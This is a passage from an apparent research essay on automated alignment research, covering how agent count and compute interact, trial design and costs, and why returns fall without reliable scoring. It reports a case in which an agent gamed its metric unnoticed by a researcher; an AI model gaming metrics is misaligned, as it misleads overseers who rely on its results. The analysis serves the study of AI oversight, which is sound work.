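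The combinations of agents and compute matter as much as their separate effects. Suppose that with a small pool of chips, five agents close 20 per cent of the gap and twenty close 22 per cent, while with a large pool they close 26 and 40 per cent. The extra agents then add 2 percentage points with the small pool and 14 with the large one. A trial that varied only the number of agents could have produced either result, depending on how many chips the researchers provided.

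To test the effect of serial time, the trial also needs teams of five agents that work four times as long as a team of twenty, with the same total labour and training compute. If the smaller teams do better, extra agents cannot fully replace extra time.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the standard deviation between repeat runs, the experiment would need about 32 runs, four for each of the eight kinds of team. At $4 an hour, inference for these runs would cost about $77,000. Detecting a difference of the same size in the effect of extra agents between pools of compute would take about 128 runs and $307,000. Neither total includes the training chips.

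Vague directions are a weak substitute for a very good idea, so a stronger test would withhold a useful mechanism from half the teams, as Chen and colleagues did in their ablations. The trial also cannot test whether institutions are the constraint, because the agents work outside the organisation that would have to use their results. It should cover at least two problems, such as weak-to-strong training and SAE design, since an answer for one agenda may not hold for another.

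### Work that no program can score

These results all depend on a reliable score. Anthropic describes the weak-to-strong task as "unusually well-suited to automation", and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. The AAR studies cover the empirical and direct kinds. Conceptual research includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, which people had largely done in both studies before the agents started.

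Choosing the wrong measure can undo the benefit of adding agents, even on tasks that a program can score. When Chen's agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 per cent on the other. More agents would have raised the first figure without necessarily helping with prompt injection in general.

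Without a score, the returns to extra agents should fall, because someone has to pick out the good results. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate with true quality at 0.35, the highest correlation that AI judges reached with expert ratings in the study by Bao and colleagues. If quality and ratings both follow a bell curve, picking the top-rated of 100 results gains about as much, on average, as picking the best of three.

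Sharing findings also helps less. On a set of computing tasks where agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better, Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Copies of one model may also agree on the same mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that shared weights and training make agents' work more correlated than human researchers' work, which raises the risk of undetected errors.

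Early case studies are mixed. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. In another run, the agents reached the maximum score immediately. They then designed new metrics, worked to improve on those, and eventually produced a correct and useful result. The second run suggests that agents can help decide what to measure, though people still had to judge whether the result was right.

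Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train AARs to judge work that is hard to verify. Researchers would then have to trust a method without the correct labels needed to calculate its PGR, and the mixed results on code and on Sonnet 4 are a reason for caution.

Researchers could hide the score to measure how quickly the returns decline. In a factorial trial, agents in half the teams would see only a fallible judge's ratings, while the researchers kept the true score hidden. If twenty agents beat five by a wide margin when they see the true score, but barely beat them when they see only the judge's ratings, then better judging would help more than adding agents on work that no program can score.
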